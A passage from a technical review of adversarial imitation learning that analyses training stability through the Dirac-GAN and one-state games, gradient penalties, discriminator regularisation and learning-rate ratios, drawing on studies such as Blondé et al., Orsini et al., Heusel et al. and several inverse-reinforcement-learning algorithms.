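The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) caps the discriminator's slope instead of pulling it towards zero. In the Dirac-GAN, the slope v must satisfy |v| ≤ 1, and the best slope is −1 when the generator is to the right of the data and 1 when it is to the left. The best slope therefore jumps when the generator crosses the data, but gradient steps can change v only gradually. Near the equilibrium, the slope is well below the cap, so the cap has no effect and the players' updates are those of the undamped linear game. Mescheder and colleagues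 prove that, with a fixed step size and a fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step, neither simultaneous nor alternating updates generally converge.

WGAN-GP replaces the cap with a one-centred penalty, which pushes the slope to 1. In the Dirac-GAN the penalty is (γ/2)(|v| − 1)², and the discriminator's update becomes

dv/dt = −u − γ sign(v)(|v| − 1)

where u is the generator's position. At the equilibrium v should be 0, but the penalty pushes v away from 0 with a force of about γ. Each discriminator step near the equilibrium therefore changes v by about hγ, however close the players are, and they cannot settle.

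A strong one-centred penalty (γ above 2) can also prevent the discriminator from ever reversing a slope that points the wrong way, because the slope would have to pass through v = 0. WGAN-GP's usual coefficient of 10 corresponds to γ = 20. At that strength, in continuous time, a generator that starts on the data with a discriminator slope of v = 0.1 drifts towards u = 20 and stays there. This problem is specific to one-dimensional inputs, because in two or more dimensions the slope is a vector that can turn around without shrinking to zero.

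Both failures depend on the fixed number of discriminator steps, and a discriminator kept at its optimum might still lead the generator to the data. Mescheder and colleagues also acknowledge that WGAN-GP has worked well in practice and leave open why.

### What changes when the learner is a policy

Unlike a GAN's generator, a policy does not receive the discriminator's slope. In a one-step task with continuous actions, however, a policy-gradient algorithm can estimate the average slope from sampled rewards alone. If the policy draws its action x from a Gaussian distribution with mean u, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to u equals the reward's average slope over that distribution. For the reward vx, this derivative is v, the direction a generator would follow under the linear loss. A zero-centred penalty therefore damps this game too, although sampling noise remains.

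When actions are discrete, as in the one-state game, the reward has no meaningful slope between them. In tasks with many steps, the slope of the immediate reward also omits an action's effect on later states. Algorithms with deterministic policies therefore usually follow the slope of the critic with respect to the action.

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested whether such a policy also benefits from the reward's gradient. They added it to the critic's gradient whenever the two pointed in similar directions. The cosine similarity between them was almost always slightly negative, so the reward's gradient was rarely added and did not improve the results. On these tasks, increasing the immediate reward and increasing the long-term return required nearly unrelated changes to the policy. If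 a gradient penalty helps such a learner, it probably does so through the critic.

### Limits on slope and limits on size

Limiting a reward's size does not limit its slope, or vice versa. A reward that rises from −1 to 1 over a distance of 0.001 has a slope of 2,000. A reward with a slope of at most 1 can still differ by 10 between two points that are 10 apart.

LS-IQ, a 2023 imitation method by Al-Hafez and colleagues, limits the size of the reward by penalising its square on a mixture of expert and learner data. Zhou and colleagues, whose algorithm uses the same kind of penalty, point out that it adds curvature but does not necessarily make the reward smooth. C-GAIL's penalty for moving D away from 1/2 also limits the reward's size.

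The two small games show why it matters whether a penalty acts on the reward's size or its slope. In the one-state game, the size penalty (κ/2)w² damps the rotation, and there is no slope to penalise. In the Dirac-GAN with reward vx, the reward is zero at the data point and vu at the learner's point, so a penalty on squared rewards is proportional to v²u². Near the equilibrium, this is too small to affect the eigenvalues, and the players keep rotating. A slope penalty of (γ/2)v² damps the rotation. Random actions give the size penalty some effect, but this fades as the policy becomes deterministic.

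### How a steep reward affects the critic

Blondé and colleagues studied off-policy learning, in which the algorithm stores past transitions and reuses them many times. The critic learns by bootstrapping, so its training target for each stored transition is the learned reward plus its own estimate for the next state. Both parts of the target change during training, because the discriminator keeps changing the reward and the critic keeps updating its estimates.

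In their explanation, instability begins when the discriminator memorises the demonstrations. The reward then has narrow peaks at the recorded pairs and is low elsewhere. Summing rewards over whole episodes tends to average out these peaks, but a bootstrapped critic reproduces them. A deterministic policy follows the critic's gradient upward and may get stuck on a false peak.

To limit this effect, they require the learned reward to be Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds some number δ. Suppose the environment and the policy are deterministic and smooth, and one step magnifies a small change in the state-action pair by at most a factor G. A change of size e now can alter the pair k steps later by at most G^k e, and the reward there by at most δG^k e. With γ again the discount factor, the true value function that the critic estimates has a slope of at most

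δ(1 + γG + γ²G² + …) = δ/(1 − γG)

if γG is below 1. The published bound is lower, δ/√(1 − γ²C), where C plays the role of G². It is incorrect because the proof replaces the square of a sum with a sum of squares. For example, if the state never changes and γ = 0.99, the value is 100 times the reward and can have a slope of 100δ, but the formula gives about 7δ. The correction makes the bound looser without changing the overall argument.

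When γG exceeds 1, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps left. Over 100 steps with γ = 0.99, it is 63δ for G = 1 and about 57,000δ for G = 1.1. Blondé and colleagues call this growth compounding variations, by analogy with the compounding errors of supervised copying. A smooth reward scales the bound down but does not stop the growth, which comes from the environment and the policy. The bound is only an upper limit, so a steep reward does not always produce a steep value function.

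Their algorithm applies the penalty to D, but the theory concerns the reward. If the slope of D is at most k, the slope of GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is at most k/(1 − D). This bound is close to k early in training, when D is near 0 on the learner's data, and is 2k when D reaches 1/2. For the alternative reward, log D, the bound is k/D, which grows without limit as D approaches 0. Blondé and colleagues give this as the reason log D did badly in their tests.

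That explanation depends on penalising D itself. If the raw score has a slope of at most k, both rewards do too, whatever the value of D. Episode length is another possible cause, because log D is always negative and a policy can raise its total reward by ending the episode early.

### The ablations by Blondé and colleagues

The main experiments used five simulated control tasks, with ten demonstrations of about 50 recorded pairs each and five random seeds. The standard penalty was one-centred with a weight of 10, applied at points chosen at random along straight lines between expert and learner pairs.

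Without the penalty, the off-policy learner earned almost no return, except on an inverted double pendulum, the easiest task. Spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weight matrix to limit how much the layer can stretch its input, helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert label of 1 with random values between 0.7 and 1.2, helped much more, but performance stayed far below the expert's. With the gradient penalty, the learner came close to the expert, and label smoothing added little.

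On-policy GAIL, which learns only from fresh data, depended much less on the penalty. On most tasks it reached peak performance without the penalty, and on Ant and Half-Cheetah it did so sooner than with it. The penalty sped up learning on Hopper and Walker 2D and gave the best result on Humanoid, the most complex task. This contrast between off-policy and on-policy learning is the paper's best evidence that the critic is involved.

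However, smoothing the critic directly was not enough. All the off-policy runs used target policy smoothing, which adds a little noise to the next action in the critic's training target, but those without a penalty on the discriminator still failed. Blondé and colleagues show that, for small noise, this smoothing acts like a penalty on the critic's slope with respect to the action. It does not limit the slope with respect to the state, so a critic smoothed with respect to both might have done better.

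They also varied the penalty itself:

- Limiting the slope to at most 1 worked about as well as pushing it to exactly 1.
- Penalising points scattered around the expert's pairs or around the learner's pairs closed most of the gap, but penalising points on the lines between them usually gave higher and steadier returns. They suggest that this creates a gradually rising reward that leads the learner towards the expert.
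- Zero-centred penalties did poorly unless their weight was very small.

The last result came from a search over the penalty's target slope and weight, apparently with the penalty still applied at points between expert and learner data, so it does not test R1 directly. A discriminator that is flat in that region cannot guide the learner, whereas R1 flattens the discriminator only on the expert's data.

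### The large comparison by Orsini and colleagues

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices. Each of the ten tasks combined an environment with a source of demonstrations. Five tasks used simulated walking robots and demonstrations from a trained agent. The other five required a simulated hand to align a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer each had two tasks, one with demonstrations from a trained agent and one with demonstrations from a person. The learner received 11 demonstrations, keeping only every twentieth state-action pair.

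The first sweep trained over 120,000 agents, each with random values for 57 settings. The second dropped the clearly poor options and trained over 250,000 more agents with 43 settings varied. Smaller experiments followed up on particular questions. The settings included four reinforcement-learning algorithms and seven ways to regularise the discriminator.

The study tested each policy ten times during training, for 50 episodes each time, and averaged the results, so agents that learned quickly scored higher. To compare two options, such as dropout and a gradient penalty, it reported the 95th percentile of scores among all the agents that used each one. This is roughly the best score to expect from trying 13 random configurations. The method favours options that work with many settings, but the ranking of regularisers stayed the same when each had its own best settings.

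Spectral normalisation performed best overall. Gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay were only slightly worse and performed about equally well. Dropout randomly disables inputs or hidden units during training, and weight decay shrinks the network's weights. Neither was designed for adversarial training, and Orsini and colleagues knew of no earlier use of them in adversarial imitation. Both worked best at strong settings, with dropout removing half the inputs and three-quarters of the hidden units, and weight decay far heavier than is usual in supervised learning.

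In a final comparison with 30 random seeds, regularisation made little or no difference on Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Walker 2D and Ant, the four tasks on which Blondé and colleagues had found a gradient penalty essential. It helped more on Humanoid and the hand tasks. Orsini and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's use of a single configuration. Results without a regulariser, for example, depended heavily on the discriminator's learning rate.

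Gradient penalties with a target slope of 1 did slightly better than those with a target of 0 in most environments. The exception was hammering with human demonstrations, where 0 was significantly better. A penalty weight of 1, one-tenth of the value Blondé and colleagues used, worked best overall.

The scale of the inputs complicates these comparisons. If a state variable is measured in centimetres instead of metres, the slope with respect to it is 100 times smaller, so a target slope of 1 constrains the reward differently in each environment. Normalising the inputs also changes the slope, which may be why Orsini and colleagues found that regularisation and input normalisation interacted strongly in some environments.

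Blondé and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that methods which directly limit the discriminator's slope were always among the top performers. They added that dropout and weight decay also limit the slope, though less directly, because dropout at rate r multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 − r, and weight decay in the last layer keeps that layer's weights small. On this view, the large study supports their account.

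The reply explains why dropout and weight decay can match a gradient penalty, but not the excellent results without any explicit regulariser. Orsini and colleagues suggest that a very low learning rate can itself regularise the discriminator. If so, a smooth reward might still be necessary even though an explicit penalty is not. Testing this would require measuring the reward's slope in the unregularised runs that succeeded. Blondé and colleagues found that, in their own runs, how consistently the discriminator met its slope limit strongly predicted performance. But the limit may also be easier to meet when the learner stays close to the expert.

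### Human demonstrations and robot motion

On the door and hammer tasks, learners given human demonstrations gained more from regularisation and did better with smaller discriminators. Orsini and colleagues infer that a discriminator can more easily overfit to a person's quirks, such as pausing before an action. A positive-unlabelled loss, which treats the learner's data as a mixture of good and bad behaviour instead of as all bad, worked best on these two tasks. The same kind of loss failed on every task that Blondé and colleagues tried, all of which used demonstrations from trained agents.

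A zero-centred penalty does help a policy in motion imitation. AMP needed a gradient penalty to train stably, and that penalty works like R1, applied to the recorded motion.

In *Generalized Animal Imitator*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a four-legged robot to run, turn, jump and backflip from recorded animal movements and computed trajectories. They report that an adversarial style reward helped the robot learn a credible gait early on, but later lacked the detail to refine it, which led to unstable training and a loss of variety. To address this, they added a reward for matching the recorded joint angles and weighted it more heavily when the discriminator scored the robot's motion poorly. They also rewarded the robot for following the recorded path of its body.

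In simulation, the full method's episodes lasted 167 steps on average, compared with 55 for a baseline that used only the discriminator's reward. On the real robot, that baseline failed completely at the backflip. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the discriminator's instability, because the full method also received two direct tracking rewards. Yang and colleagues' main experiments also did not vary a gradient penalty. The results suggest that a policy may need more detailed feedback than a discriminator provides, and limiting the discriminator's slope would not supply it.

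### Damping, an easier task for the critic, or less overfitting

Evidence from imitation learning suggests that damping is not the main benefit of gradient penalties. Zero-centred penalties should damp better, because one-centred penalties keep the reward sloped even after the learner has matched the expert, but in experiments one-centred penalties have usually done as well or better. On-policy GAIL often learned well without any penalty, even though its training dynamics can also rotate. AMP is the clearest evidence that damping is the main benefit.

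The success of weight decay is consistent with damping. In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator's only parameter is its slope v, so weight decay and R1 are the same term, (γ/2)v². A method designed to prevent overfitting can therefore also damp the game, and comparing final returns cannot separate the two effects.

The difference between on-policy and off-policy results supports the idea that a smooth reward makes the critic's task easier. This idea cannot be the whole explanation, because Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on the same tasks without an explicit regulariser, and on-policy GAIL also gained from the penalty on Humanoid.

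Overfitting explains more of the evidence. It explains why dropout and weight decay work about as well as methods designed for GANs, and why human demonstrations need more regularisation and smaller discriminators. Blondé and colleagues' own account also begins with overfitting, as a discriminator that memorises the demonstrations produces the peaks that the critic then struggles to fit. These methods most likely help mainly by preventing overfitting, and off-policy learners probably benefit more because their critics are sensitive to the resulting peaks. An experiment could test this by holding out some demonstrations and comparing D on them with D on the training demonstrations. If a penalty improved the policy without narrowing the gap, preventing overfitting would be a poor explanation for the penalty's success.

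## Which player should learn faster

If one player adapts quickly enough to keep up with every change the other makes, the slower player in effect optimises a single function, and the rotation disappears. The step-size ratio τ, the discriminator's learning rate divided by the policy's, determines which player learns faster. GAN researchers usually speed up the discriminator. This makes τ large and approximates the min-max reading of adversarial imitation, in which the policy faces a fully trained discriminator. Theorists of inverse reinforcement learning usually speed up the policy and let the reward change slowly, which makes τ small and approximates the max-min reading, in which each candidate reward faces the policy that is best for it.

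### How a fast player removes the rotation

In the one-state game with the quadratic penalty (κ/2)w² on the reward, the payoff is w(q − p) − (κ/2)w². For a fixed p, the best reward is w = (q − p)/κ, and gradient steps take w towards it exponentially fast. If the policy moves slowly enough, w is always close to this value. Substituting it into the payoff gives the function that the policy then descends:

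(q − p)²/(2κ)

Its only minimum is at p = q. The policy does not overshoot, because the reward falls to zero just as the learner reaches the expert's frequency.

Two-timescale analysis generalises this argument. It requires that the fast player's gradient steps converge to a best response, and that this best response change gradually as the slow player moves. Without the penalty, the best reward is 1 when p is below q and −1 when p is above q, so it jumps at p = q, where the players should settle.

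### The two time-scale rule for GANs

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, apply this analysis to GANs. At step n, the discriminator learns at the rate b(n) and the generator at the rate a(n). They make five assumptions:

1. Both players' gradients are Lipschitz in the parameters. This excludes networks with ReLU activations, a common type.
2. Each rate has an infinite sum over all steps and its square has a finite sum. The ratio a(n)/b(n) tends to zero.
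3. The noise in the gradient estimates averages to zero and has bounded variance.
4. For every fixed generator, the discriminator's updates lead to a stable attractor, which shifts at a limited rate as the generator changes. If the discriminator stays at this attractor, the generator's updates lead to a stable attractor too.
5. The parameters stay bounded.

A 1997 theorem by Borkar then guarantees that the pair converges, with probability 1, to the generator's attractor and the corresponding discriminator. Heusel and colleagues note that with equal timescales, one can prove only that the players keep returning to a possibly very large neighbourhood of the solution. In their experiments, separate learning rates outperformed ordinary training on several image datasets and one text dataset.

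The rates a(n) = 1/n and b(n) = 1/n^0.6 satisfy the second assumption. Their ratio τ is about 16 after 1,000 steps and 250 after a million, and it keeps growing.

The theorem depends mostly on its fourth assumption, that each player would settle if the other did not interfere. The theorem then combines the two results. The Dirac-GAN violates this assumption because, as Mescheder and colleagues point out, it has no optimal discriminator unless the generator matches the data. Even then, every slope is equally good, so none is an attractor. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium are ±(i/2)√τ, so a faster discriminator only speeds up the rotation.

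An unregularised imitation discriminator has a similar problem if the expert's and learner's state-action pairs do not overlap, because its raw scores grow without limit. Heusel and colleagues suggest weight decay as one way to provide the missing attractor.

### A finite ratio is enough

Learning-rate ratios that keep growing tend to work badly in practice. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) explains that the fast player settles too early and progress stalls. It also shows that a fixed ratio can give a similar guarantee.

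Let x be the parameters of the slow, minimising player and y those of the fast, maximising player. At a point where both gradients are zero, let A be the matrix of the payoff's second derivatives in x, B the matrix of mixed derivatives, and −C the matrix of second derivatives in y. The point is a strict local minmax if C and

A + BC⁻¹Bᵀ

are both positive definite. The condition on C makes y a strict local best response to x. The second matrix is the curvature of the function that the slow player descends when the fast player keeps up.

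Theorem 3 of Fiez and Ratliff states that, if neither matrix is singular, training is stable near the point for every τ above some finite τ* if and only if the point is a strict local minmax. As τ grows, the eigenvalues split into two groups. One approaches the eigenvalues of −(A + BC⁻¹Bᵀ), and the other grows in proportion to τ times the eigenvalues of −C.

In one example, each player controls a single variable and the payoff is −x²/2 − xy − y²/4. The minimising player's own curvature pushes it away from x = 0, and the maximising player's response pushes it back. At equal learning rates, that response comes too late and both players spiral outward. They converge if the maximising player learns more than twice as fast (τ > 2). A companion result shows that raising τ has the opposite effect on a stable point that is not a strict local minmax, which becomes unstable above some finite ratio.

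Fiez and Ratliff find τ* by tracking the sums of all pairs of eigenvalues. Stability can change only when an eigenvalue crosses the imaginary axis, and a conjugate pair then sums to zero. The product of all these sums is a polynomial in τ, and τ* is its largest positive root, or zero if it has none. The calculation needs the second derivatives at the equilibrium, so practitioners cannot use it to choose a ratio before training has found that equilibrium. The theorem also applies only near the equilibrium, and the players may still cycle elsewhere.

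The Dirac-GAN falls outside the theorem because its C is zero. Fiez and Ratliff prove, under the assumptions of Mescheder and colleagues, that a GAN with a zero-centred gradient penalty is stable near its equilibrium for every positive τ, including values below 1. The penalty therefore makes training converge, and the ratio affects how fast. In their experiments on photographs of faces and small objects, the best ratio depended on the strength of the penalty.

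### Unequal rates in the one-state game

With the quadratic penalty and unequal rates, the gradient steps become

dp/dt = w and dw/dt = τ(q − p − κw)

The eigenvalues solve x² + τκx + τ = 0, where τ is the discriminator's learning speed relative to the learner's. If κ = 0, they are ±i√τ, so the players cycle at every τ, and (p − q)² + w²/τ stays constant. For example, if q = 0.7 and play starts at p = 0.4 and w = 0, the learner swings between 0.4 and 1 both when the speeds are equal and when the discriminator is four times faster. The faster discriminator halves the time per cycle and doubles the swing in the reward. With simultaneous steps of 0.1, the distance from equilibrium grows by 37% per cycle at τ = 1 and more than triples per cycle at τ = 16.

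Capping the reward shrinks the learner's swing when the ratio τ is large. If w cannot exceed 1 in size, it stays at the cap until the learner reaches q and only then begins to fall. In continuous time, this limits the swing to 1/√τ on either side of q, or 0.1 at τ = 100. The swing never stops, but a fast enough discriminator makes it small.

If κ is positive, the rotation disappears at τ = 4/κ², which is 16 for κ = 0.5. The table gives the eigenvalues for this penalty. Only the discriminator's learning rate is raised in the middle column, and only the policy's is lowered in the last column.

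| Ratio τ | Discriminator speeds up | Policy slows down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 ± 0.97i | −0.25 ± 0.97i |
| 4 | −1 ± 1.73i | −0.25 ± 0.43i |
| 16 | −4 (twice) | −0.25 (twice) |
| 100 | −2.09 and −47.9 | −0.021 and −0.48 |

Speeding up the discriminator makes the players converge faster, by up to 16 times at τ = 16. Beyond that, convergence slows as the slower eigenvalue rises from −4 towards −2, the value for a policy that descends (q − p)²/(2κ). A discriminator that responds instantly reduces the reward in proportion to the remaining error, so the learner approaches q more and more slowly. A slight lag keeps the reward higher for longer, so the learner gets there sooner.

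Slowing the policy gives no such gain. Up to τ = 16, it removes the rotation but does not change the rate of convergence, and at τ = 100 convergence is 12 times slower than with equal rates. This matters in practice because the discriminator's learning rate has an upper limit. With simultaneous updates, the policy's step can be anything below 0.5 for τ up to 16, but at τ = 100 it must be below 0.042, or the discriminator's steps become too large.

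### When the curvature belongs to the policy

If the policy has an entropy bonus of weight λ and the reward has no penalty, the bonus has a curvature of λ/(q(1 − q)) near the saddle point. This equals 0.5 when q = 0.7 and λ = 0.105. The eigenvalues then solve x² + 0.5x + τ = 0. The players' roles are reversed from the previous case, so the rotation disappears when the policy learns at least 16 times faster than the discriminator.

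A fast discriminator weakens the damping in this game and requires the policy to take smaller steps. At τ = 16, the swings shrink by only a third per turn, compared with about 80% at equal rates, and the policy's step must be below 0.03 instead of 0.5. Even a discriminator that responds instantly would give the policy a reward that jumps between its limits.

The player whose own loss is curved should therefore learn faster, because only that player has a well-defined response to keep up with. If both losses have a curvature of 0.5, equal learning rates already give eigenvalues of −0.5 ± i, and making either player about 18 times faster than the other removes the rotation.

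With a fast policy, the reward player climbs a familiar function. The policy's best response to w is p = σ(w/λ), where σ is the sigmoid. Substituting it into the payoff gives

wq − λ log(1 + e^(w/λ)) = λ[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

The bracket on the right is the average log-likelihood of the expert's actions under the learner's policy. Adversarial training with a fast-learning, entropy-regularised policy therefore fits a reward by maximum likelihood.

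### Slow rewards in inverse reinforcement learning

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, turn this idea into an algorithm for tasks with many steps. For each reward r_θ, let π_θ be the one policy that maximises discounted reward plus entropy. The algorithm looks for the θ that makes the expert's recorded actions most likely under π_θ. Each round has three steps:

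1. Compute the value Q(s,a) of each action under the current reward and policy, including future entropy.
2. Set the new policy proportional to exp(Q(s,a)).
3. Sample one expert trajectory and one from the new policy, and move θ to raise the expert's return relative to the learner's.

The third step resembles an adversarial update, with a linear payoff instead of GAIL's logarithmic one. The policy and the reward each get one update per round, but the policy learns faster because, under a fixed reward, step 2 multiplies the error in Q by at most the discount factor γ. Each reward update adds an error of at most 2L times the change in θ, where L limits how strongly the optimal values depend on θ. If θ moves by at most d per round, the error settles at or below 2Ld/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 this bound is 200Ld, so tasks with long horizons need very small reward steps.

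Zeng and colleagues therefore set the reward's step size to α₀/K^σ for a run of K rounds, with σ between 0 and 1. At σ = 1/2, the gap in log-probabilities between the current policy and π_θ, averaged over the run, falls as 1/√K, and so does the average squared gradient of the likelihood. Bringing these averages below ε takes about 1/ε² rounds. The theorem assumes exact values in step 1, a smooth reward function, and an environment whose state distribution soon becomes nearly independent of where the agent started. It guarantees a small gradient, which implies a global optimum only when the reward is linear in θ.

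In the one-state game with λ = 1, the second step finds the best policy at once, and the reward update becomes w ← w + α(q − σ(w)). The reward converges to log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, for any step size α below 8. Rotation is impossible because only one variable is left to adjust. If the expert always takes action 1, no finite reward is best because the likelihood keeps rising as w grows, but the gradient still tends to zero.

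In experiments with one expert trajectory per task, the method scored 4,505 on the two-legged Walker when the reward depended on both state and action. GAIL scored 1,113 and the expert 5,344. The two methods differ in their objectives as well as their learning speeds, so the gap does not isolate the benefit of learning the reward slowly. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) extends the same analysis to random rewards and risk-averse policies. It also obtains a bound of order 1/ε², assuming that each policy-improvement step is exact.

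### Neural-network rewards

*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) drops two of these idealisations. Two-layer neural networks represent both the reward and the action values, and the algorithm improves its value estimates with one sampled update per round instead of computing them exactly. The squared gradient then falls only as K^(−1/8) after K rounds, so reducing it to ε takes about 1/ε⁸ rounds. Halving ε takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times when the values are exact.

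An alternative version makes k + 2 value updates in round k. It needs about 1/ε⁴ rounds, but its updates over K rounds add up to roughly K²/2, which is again of order 1/ε⁸. By these bounds, the single loop does not reduce the total number of value updates.

Their claim of global optimality depends on very wide networks. As the width m grows, the payoff comes within about 1/√m of being concave in the reward's parameters, so a point with a small gradient is close to the best. Narrower networks leave an error that more training cannot remove. One part of this error shrinks only as m^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times the width.

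In the theorem, the critic's steps shrink as K^(−3/4) and the reward's as K^(−σ). The bound on the squared gradient has the same order for every σ from 1/8 to 7/8, but the reward learns more slowly than the critic only when σ exceeds 3/4. Zhang and colleagues appear to recommend σ = 1/8, though they print it with a minus sign. At that value, the reward's steps would be much larger than the critic's, which contradicts their explanation that the reward should change slowly.

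In the experiments, the reward clearly learned slowly. It took one gradient step, at a learning rate of 0.0001, after every ten episodes of policy training. The baselines' policies and critics used a learning rate of 0.003. On Walker, the method scored 5,182 and GAIL scored 1,023.

### Limiting how far the reward moves

A small learning rate only indirectly limits how much the reward changes. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) limit the change directly in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*. They claim that, as a result, the likelihood of the expert's behaviour never falls from one round to the next.

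Their starting point is an approximation to the likelihood: the expert's return minus the old policy's, both under the new reward. It has the same value and slope as the true likelihood at the old reward but ignores the policy's later response. Chen and colleagues prove that the true likelihood is at least

approximation − Cε

where ε is the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair. Choosing the reward that maximises this lower bound cannot reduce the likelihood. The proof assumes a finite set of actions, bounded rewards and exact policy optimisation, meaning that the policy is fully optimal for the current reward before each reward update.

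However, the constant C is so large that the exact method never changes the reward. If no reward changes by more than ε, the approximation can improve by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), because the occupancy measures of two policies differ by at most 2/(1 − γ) in total. C is always larger than 2/(1 − γ). With two actions, γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, C is about 1.1 billion, while the maximum gain is 200 per unit of ε. The lower bound is therefore highest at the old reward, and the likelihood never falls only because the reward stays the same. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large and that the bound may peak at the old reward, but they do not address the second problem.

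A penalty proportional to the square of the change avoids the problem, at least in the one-state game with λ = 1. In that game, the likelihood's second derivative is never below −1/4, so changing w by Δ raises the likelihood by at least (q − p)Δ − Δ²/8. This lower bound is largest at Δ = 4(q − p). Starting from w = 0, a step of that size raises w to 0.8 and the learner's frequency from 0.5 to 0.69. The guarantee still requires an exact policy.

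The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with a coefficient that rises when the reward has changed by more than a target amount and falls when it has changed by less. It measures the change on sampled state-action pairs. It also trains the policy for only a few rounds of soft actor-critic, a standard entropy-regularised algorithm, so the proof no longer applies.

PIRO still scored higher than the method of Zeng and colleagues on all five simulated walking robots, including 5,644 against 4,795 on Walker, and its learning curves were steadier. That method is the most informative comparison because PIRO reduces to it when each iteration has one policy round, one reward step and no penalty. PIRO also used more computation per iteration. The results support controlling the reward's movement, but they cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the extra updates.

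### Why the two traditions choose differently

Solving a classification problem takes less computation than solving a reinforcement-learning problem, which favours a fast discriminator, as in the nested loop of Guan and colleagues. A GAN generator's loss also has no curvature in the generator's own parameters at the equilibrium, so a regularised discriminator is the natural choice for the fast player.

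An entropy bonus gives the policy's objective curvature, but the policy also depends on a third learner, the critic. The critic's estimates lag behind the reward, so if the reward changes too quickly, the policy is updated to suit an outdated reward. Heusel and colleagues cite earlier theory in which the critic has to learn faster than the policy. Combined with a slow reward, this means the critic learns fastest, followed by the policy and then the reward.

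The player with the higher learning rate may still not be the one that changes faster. Heusel and colleagues warn that a player's learning rate does not directly determine how much it disturbs the other player, so a generator with the higher rate may still disturb the discriminator only slightly. A small change to a reward network can completely change the best policy, and a large change to a policy network may barely affect its actions.

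### The very slow discriminators of the large comparison

The large study by Orsini and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on learning rates in imitation. Some discriminators performed best at a rate of 10⁻⁶, the lowest in the main experiment, while the best rates for the reinforcement-learning algorithm were 100 to 300 times higher, between 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. In a further experiment, rates below 10⁻⁶ brought no improvement.

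This held only for discriminators with no regulariser, with a positive-unlabelled loss, or with a bonus for uncertain outputs. The last two change the discriminator's loss but not its network. With spectral normalisation, gradient penalties, dropout or weight decay, the discriminator's learning rate made little difference.

Two-timescale theory offers one explanation, since a slow reward gives the policy and critic time to keep up. The study also found that the discriminator did best when it drew the learner's examples from as large a store of past experience as possible, which fits this explanation. Such a store changes little from one policy to the next, so it slows the discriminator's response at any learning rate. But low learning rates did not help the regularised discriminators, and doubling the number of discriminator updates slightly improved results on the simulated-hand tasks. Neither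 result would be expected if the policy always needed a slow reward.

The other explanation, and the one Orsini and colleagues suspect, is that a low learning rate regularises the discriminator. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's step to roughly the learning rate, so at a rate of 10⁻⁶ a weight can move by only about 1 over a million updates. This gives the discriminator less opportunity to memorise 11 demonstrations, which explains why the effect disappears under other forms of regularisation. It also fits the finding that the best learning rates were lower for human demonstrations, which are easier to overfit, than for demonstrations from trained agents.

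Regularisation is the better-supported explanation, but the policy's ability to keep up with the reward could also explain the results. Weight decay and limits on the slope may also reduce how far the reward moves per update, which would let the policy keep up at higher learning rates. An experiment could separate the two explanations by leaving an unregularised discriminator at a high rate and giving the policy and critic many more updates per discriminator update. If that worked as well as a rate of 10⁻⁶, the explanation would be the policy's ability to keep up, because the discriminator could still memorise the demonstrations.

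## Why sequential control weakens the guarantees for GANs

The GAN theorems on damping, gradient penalties and step-size ratios describe a generator that turns noise into a finished sample in one step. A policy produces its samples by acting in an environment, often for hundreds of steps. In *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019) consider GAIL generally less stable than a GAN because optimising a policy is often harder than training a single network. Some differences between the two settings invalidate a proof, while others only add noise or slow convergence.

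### The environment blocks the discriminator's gradient

A GAN updates its generator using the chain rule, which multiplies the discriminator's gradient by the gradient of the generator's output. In GAIL this chain breaks in two places, because the policy samples its action at random and the environment, whose dynamics the learner does not know, produces the next state.

Policy-gradient methods avoid both breaks with a score-function estimate. For each action in an episode, they compute

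∇ log π(a|s) × (sum of the learned rewards that followed)

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. Actions that high rewards followed become more likely. The average of this quantity over many episodes gives the gradient of the expected return, and the calculation uses only the reward's value, never its slope.

The disadvantage of the score-function estimate is that it is noisy. Suppose an episode lasts one step, the policy draws its action x from a Gaussian distribution with mean u, and the reward is vx. The true gradient with respect to u is v, which the chain rule would recover exactly from one sample. The score-function estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.4v per sample, even after subtracting the average reward, so it needs 200 samples to reach a standard error of 10%. Now suppose the episode lasts T steps and each action earns its own reward in the same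 way. The sum of rewards used for the first action then includes T − 1 rewards that the action did not influence, which raises the variance of its gradient estimate from 2v² to (T + 1)v². With T = 1,000, reaching a standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 episodes.

This noise alone does not invalidate the two time-scale theorem of Heusel and colleagues, which allows errors that average to zero and have bounded variance. A critic reduces the noise by replacing the sampled sum with an estimate, but the estimate's errors need not average to zero, so the policy may converge to the wrong point.

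Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, restore the chain instead. They point out that the discriminator's slope with respect to the state contains useful information. With D as the probability of "expert", the best discriminator satisfies

D/(1 − D) = [π_E(a|s)/π(a|s)] × [ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)]

The first ratio compares how the expert and the learner act in state s, and the second compares how often they visit s. The slope of the second ratio indicates which way the learner should steer its future states, but GAIL cannot use this slope.

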